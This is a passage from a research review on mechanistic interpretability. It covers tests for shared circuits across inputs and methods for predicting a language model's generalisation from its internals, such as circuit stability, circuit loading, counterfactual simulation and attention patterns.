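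But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supply something the model needs to answer, but apparently nothing about the particular country or city. They would have passed a test of carry-over that used only ablation.

Yavuz's other experiment used questions that require an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is "Simba" usually made the model answer "Simba" instead, so these neurons do respond to the content of the question. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 reversed the model's preference, copying either of two separate subsets was enough. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the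 right answer considerably, so a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence of what the neurons represent, and a switch to a particular predicted answer is stronger evidence.

Together, these experiments suggest five tests for the claim that two kinds of input share a mechanism:

1. **Match the full model.** Keep only the selected connections, at the right word positions where these matter, and compare the circuit with the model on both kinds of input. The circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers, and a score far above 1 counts against it.
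2. **Repeat the search.** Differences between the two kinds of input mean little unless they exceed the differences between repeated searches on one kind.
3. **Test the parts that differ.** Check whether connections found on only one kind of input also help with the other. Then look for separate groups of prompts within the shared circuit, since it may combine two mechanisms.
4. **Exchange information partway through.** Copy an intermediate result from one kind of input into the other and predict the new answer in advance. The exchange has to happen before the model has settled on its answer.
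5. **Use comparisons with known outcomes.** The circuit should explain related inputs better than it explains unrelated tasks, because some components matter for almost everything. The same procedure should also find a difference where the mechanisms are known to differ.

None of these studies passes all five tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues come closest, but they may have swapped the information too late in the computation to show how the model reached its answer. The English number direction that changed the verb in Spanish sentences is a better example of the fourth test, because later neurons still had to turn that information into a choice of verb. But that experiment did not include repeated searches or a case with known differences.

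## Predicting generalisation from a model's internals

Explaining measured behaviour with a circuit is easier than using a model's internals to predict how the model will perform on untested inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such predictions can decide between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male. A neuron that is active whenever the text mentions a doctor could represent the profession or the gender, and only text that separates the two, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can show which.

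Researchers have tried to predict generalisation using four kinds of internal evidence: the importance of each connection, the overlap between circuits, the value of an intermediate variable, and attention patterns.

### Circuit stability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) starts from the idea that a model generalises better if it uses one method throughout a task. A model that learns a separate algorithm for each input length will fail beyond some length because its capacity is limited.

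An ordinary circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. Sun instead uses a soft circuit, which gives every connection e a number:

importance of e = average over examples of (error with e ablated − error of the full model)

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the connections by importance in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

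where n is the number of connections. Suppose that five connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks. If there are several ways to divide up the task, the lowest average counts.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections. Each number had between one and eight digits, which made 64 subtasks, and Sun estimated a soft circuit for each with EAP-IG. Linking all subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families:

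- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has one digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one family, so all the subtasks share some important connections. That is unsurprising, since Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks share most of their components in Gemma-2 models. Between 0.5 and 0.53, the sums with a longer first number separated from those with a longer second number.

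This separation suggests that the model does not treat a + b and b + a as the same problem. If it did, it could swap the numbers and be equally accurate on both. Sun tested 1,000 sums per subtask and found that the model was generally more accurate when the first number was longer. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

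Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun reports exponential fits for two families, both with an R² above 0.99. But the curve has three adjustable parameters and each family has only about eight subtasks, so a close fit is not very informative.

The families match real differences in accuracy, but this is not yet a forecast. Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same 64 subtasks, and the method for finding the circuits uses the correct answers, which anyone could use to test the model directly. The direction of cause is also unclear, because failing at a subtask might itself lead a model to rely on different connections. A low correlation between two circuits also doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses a different method, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that even repeated searches on the same kind of input produce different circuits.

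Sun accepts that different soft circuits can implement the same algorithm, but still considers this duplication a weakness in the model. Duplicate mechanisms make a model's description longer, and in learning theory a longer description gives a weaker guarantee of generalisation.

A second experiment shows that stability is not always desirable. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions such as "not (True)". Adding brackets never changes the value of an expression that contains only "not", so a good model should use the same circuit with and without them. Phi-1.5 used different circuits, and brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. Brackets can change the value of an expression that also contains "and". Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these expressions, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Interpreting a difference between circuits therefore requires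 knowing in advance which inputs call for the same method.

When the right division into subtasks is unknown, Sun suggests dividing the examples at random. On a set of true-or-false statements about sport, asking two larger models to reason step by step increased both their accuracy and the correlation between random fifths of the data. But random fifths contain the same kinds of question, so this correlation measures how much the estimated circuit varies from sample to sample, not how well it carries over to a different kind of input.

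### Overlap with the circuit for digits

De Varda and colleagues trace whatever answer a model gives, so the answer doesn't have to be correct. They tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 sums of two or three terms, each written in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. For every sum they made a counterpart with the signs flipped, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. They recorded the model's answer to each and measured how strongly its output favoured the answer to the original over the answer to the counterpart, on a scale where the flipped sum scores 0 and the original scores 1.

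Attribution patching then estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to this preference at the last position of the prompt. The digit circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average contribution on sums written in digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
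| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models do better on formats that share more neurons with digits. Models with more overlap also did better in English and Spanish. These correlations are uncertain because they come from 13 models in six families, and larger models may have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

The comparison of individual sums within one model does not have this problem. Here de Varda and colleagues measured how much each sum relies on the digit circuit, which they call its loading:

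loading = sum over neurons in the digit circuit of (activation on the sum − activation on the flipped sum) × slope

Suppose the circuit had three neurons, with activation differences of 2, 1 and 0.5 and slopes of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The loading is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so these neurons account for roughly 40% of the model's preference.

Sums that a model got right had higher loadings. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation was 0.38 in English, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in correctness, and slightly lower in the other two languages.

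Low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. When a sum written in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. When the sum did engage the circuit, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. This may be because the analysis covers only the last position of the prompt. If the model encodes "forty-four" incorrectly at an earlier position, the digit circuit may correctly add the wrong numbers.

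The low accuracy on words also contributes to this asymmetry. The median model gets more than 90% of the sums in Italian wrong, so a forecast that every sum will fail would be right that often without any knowledge of circuits. Loading is useful because it identifies the sums that a model is more likely than usual to get right.

The group repeated the test with activation patching. They copied the digit circuit's activations from the original sum into the flipped one and measured how much of the original preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, more of it returned on sums that the model got right than on sums it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32. Random neurons from the same layers had a much weaker relationship with correctness. The digit circuit therefore affects the answers to sums in words, and affects them more when those answers are right.

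It is less clear what these neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also built circuits from each of the other formats, using samples in which 80% of the answers were correct. Every format's circuit predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. They take this as a sign that all four formats use one arithmetic circuit to different degrees. But neurons that help to produce any confident numerical answer would give a similar result. A useful comparison would be the circuit for a task that ends in a number but needs no arithmetic, such as recalling a date.

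A circuit built only from digit sums that the model got wrong did not predict success on sums written in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. This circuit may also have been noisier, because it averaged over 400 sums, while the circuit built from right answers averaged over 1,600.

Finally, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with simpler predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes that they had trained on 2,000 digit sums to tell right answers from wrong ones. The other two measured the model's confidence. One was the average log-probability of its answer, and the other was the entropy of its prediction for the first token of the answer:

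entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each of the two best predictors accounted for when all five were in the same statistical model:

| Format | Loading on the digit circuit | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
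| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes, even though the probes were trained on labelled examples. It also added information that the other predictors lacked. But entropy was the best single predictor, and it does not require looking inside the model.

### Checking an intermediate variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from a hypothesis about what a circuit computes, which neither of the previous methods needs. In the IOI task, for example, they assume that the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and then copies the name at that position. The position is the intermediate variable, and GPT-2 Small's circuit also relies on it.

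They first locate the variable in the residual stream. A training procedure searches for a subspace with the following property: if researchers copy its contents from one prompt into another, the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then

new activation = (I − QᵀQ) × old activation + QᵀQ × activation from the other prompt

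The first term keeps everything outside the subspace, and the second supplies the new contents.

Counterfactual simulation uses this subspace to judge answers on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose a prompt names the Chinese poets Li Bai and Du Fu, in that order, and the model answers "Du Fu". If the model used the usual method, the subspace should represent "second".

1. Take a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one with Mary first and John second, where the answer is "Mary".
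2. Copy the contents of the subspace from the prompt about the poets into this one.
3. Check whether the answer changes to "John", the second name.
4. Repeat this with other prompts that the model answers correctly. The share of answers that match the prediction is the score.

A score near 1 means the variable clearly represents "second" and the model can use it in other contexts. A low score suggests that the model produced "Du Fu" in some other way, so the answer is less likely to be right. The test does not require the correct answer to the new prompt. However, it could miss a consistent mistake, because the score would still be high if the model wrongly inferred "second" and used it.

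Value probing is an alternative that needs less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.98, the model's answer is probably right, whereas a probability of 0.55 would suggest that the answer may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with IOI and four other tasks:

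- **PriceTag:** decide whether a price falls within a given range.
- **RAVEL:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, they made two changes that should not affect the method but reduced the model's accuracy. They then scored equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

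On familiar prompts, simpler methods were often nearly as good or better. On MMLU, the model's confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. On PriceTag, a probe that had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones at the last token of the prompt scored 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. The differences were larger on changed prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
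|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag: another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL: different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: an extra, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker, perhaps partly because a linear classifier can be very confident about activations unlike any in its training data.

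The advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. In one version of RAVEL, both worked examples used cities from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

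The method depends on a good hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues could only assume that the model chooses an option by its position, because the questions have little in common except their format. This may explain why the method had only a small advantage on MMLU. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate an answer for each prompt that receives the copied variable, so they did not run it on a model with 70 billion parameters.

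### Attention patterns in 270 small models

All three approaches so far require running the model on the new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict behaviour from familiar inputs alone. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules:

- **Equal count:** a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
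- **Nested:** a string is valid if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before its opening partner.

Every training string satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(()((". A model could therefore get nearly everything right by learning either rule, and all 270 models did. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, like "())(()", so only a model that used the nested rule would reject them.

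The models differed widely on these strings. About a quarter accepted all of them, in line with the equal-count rule, while a tenth rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They did not apply this rule to familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

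To predict which rule a model follows, they looked at where its heads attend from the end of a string. In "())(()", the number of unclosed brackets after each position is

1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0

The negative value at position 3 violates the nested rule. A head tracks violations if it gives all violating positions more attention than the others, or gives them all less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violating and non-violating positions.

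Models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings usually followed the nested rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the test strings had no such head and evidently applied the rule in some other way.

However, a model's training settings often predicted its generalisation better than its hierarchical heads did. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns. On models left out when fitting the predictors, the training settings gave an AUC-ROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for hierarchical heads. When the left-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the others had, the training settings scored 0.54, little better than guessing, while hierarchical heads scored 0.73.

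The researchers found a weaker version of the same effect in 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") or the main one ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one. Of the models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% moved the main one in the new sentences. But the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models did so, so knowing that a model has such a head only modestly improves the prediction.

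### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answer can reliably predict whether it will succeed. Their tables allow a fairly direct check because they compare the same kind of probe trained on the subspace that carries the causal variable and on the rest of the residual stream. The probe on the causal variable did better in seven of the ten changed settings, and in two of the other three the difference was at most 0.01.

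Li and colleagues argue that a predictor need not be a cause. They point out that geneticists can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without knowing the mechanism. Likewise, an attention pattern could be a sign of the rule a model has learned, even if the model does not use the pattern to apply that rule.

They tested this with an ablation that made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. One type of hierarchical head always attends more to violations. In models where heads behaved this way on the test strings, the ablation made the model less likely to follow the nested rule, as expected if the heads help to apply it. Another type attends to violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. In models with these heads, the ablation made the model *more* likely to follow the nested rule, so the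 heads work against the rule even though their presence is associated with it.

This reversal has limited relevance to the forecast because it occurs when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings, whereas the forecast uses only familiar strings. A quarter of the heads classified as the second type on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. The pattern used for the forecast may therefore have partly caused the behaviour it was used to predict.

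The question-forming models are a clearer example of an internal property that predicts generalisation without causing it. Ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

The bracket models also show that a causal test on familiar data can be a poor guide to behaviour on new data. The ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation on familiar data alone would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. Lee and colleagues cite a similar failure in a language model, where researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chats, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

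A feature can affect a model's answer without being a good predictor of whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of its correctness, probably because the model computes them correctly whether its final answer is right or wrong.

The two groups also predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right, and a feature that merely accompanies right answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change. Li and colleagues predict which of many similar models learned a given rule, and they can check which patterns accompany that rule across all the models. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model trained on the same data with different settings, so the causal approach is currently more practical for such models.

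### What the forecasts require

| Method | Needed in advance | Runs the model on the new inputs? | Compared with simpler predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit stability | subtasks, their answers, and which should share a method | yes | no comparison |
| Loading on a circuit | a format that the model handles well | yes | similar to entropy in English, weaker in Spanish and Italian |
| Counterfactual simulation | a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, and prompts the model answers correctly | yes | usually better than confidence on changed prompts |
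| Attention patterns | many models trained on the same task | no | worse than training settings, unless these are new |

The results for confidence seem to conflict, since it predicted well on sums in words but poorly on many of Huang and colleagues' changed prompts. This may be partly because the answers differ in length. A sum has a short answer, so uncertainty about its first token is informative. On PriceTag, the model may reason at length before answering yes or no, and by then it may be confident in the wrong conclusion. The groups also measured confidence differently. Huang and colleagues used the probability of the chosen tokens, whereas entropy was the best predictor in the arithmetic study. Nobody has yet compared entropy, circuit loading and counterfactual simulation on the same tasks.

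*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that may provide a common test on harder problems, at the level of mathematical olympiads. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases.

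In the organisers' trial on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points between parts of the data, so the probe may be barely better than guessing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. Entrants may use any signal, including output token probabilities, so a winning entry might not rely on the model's internal mechanisms.
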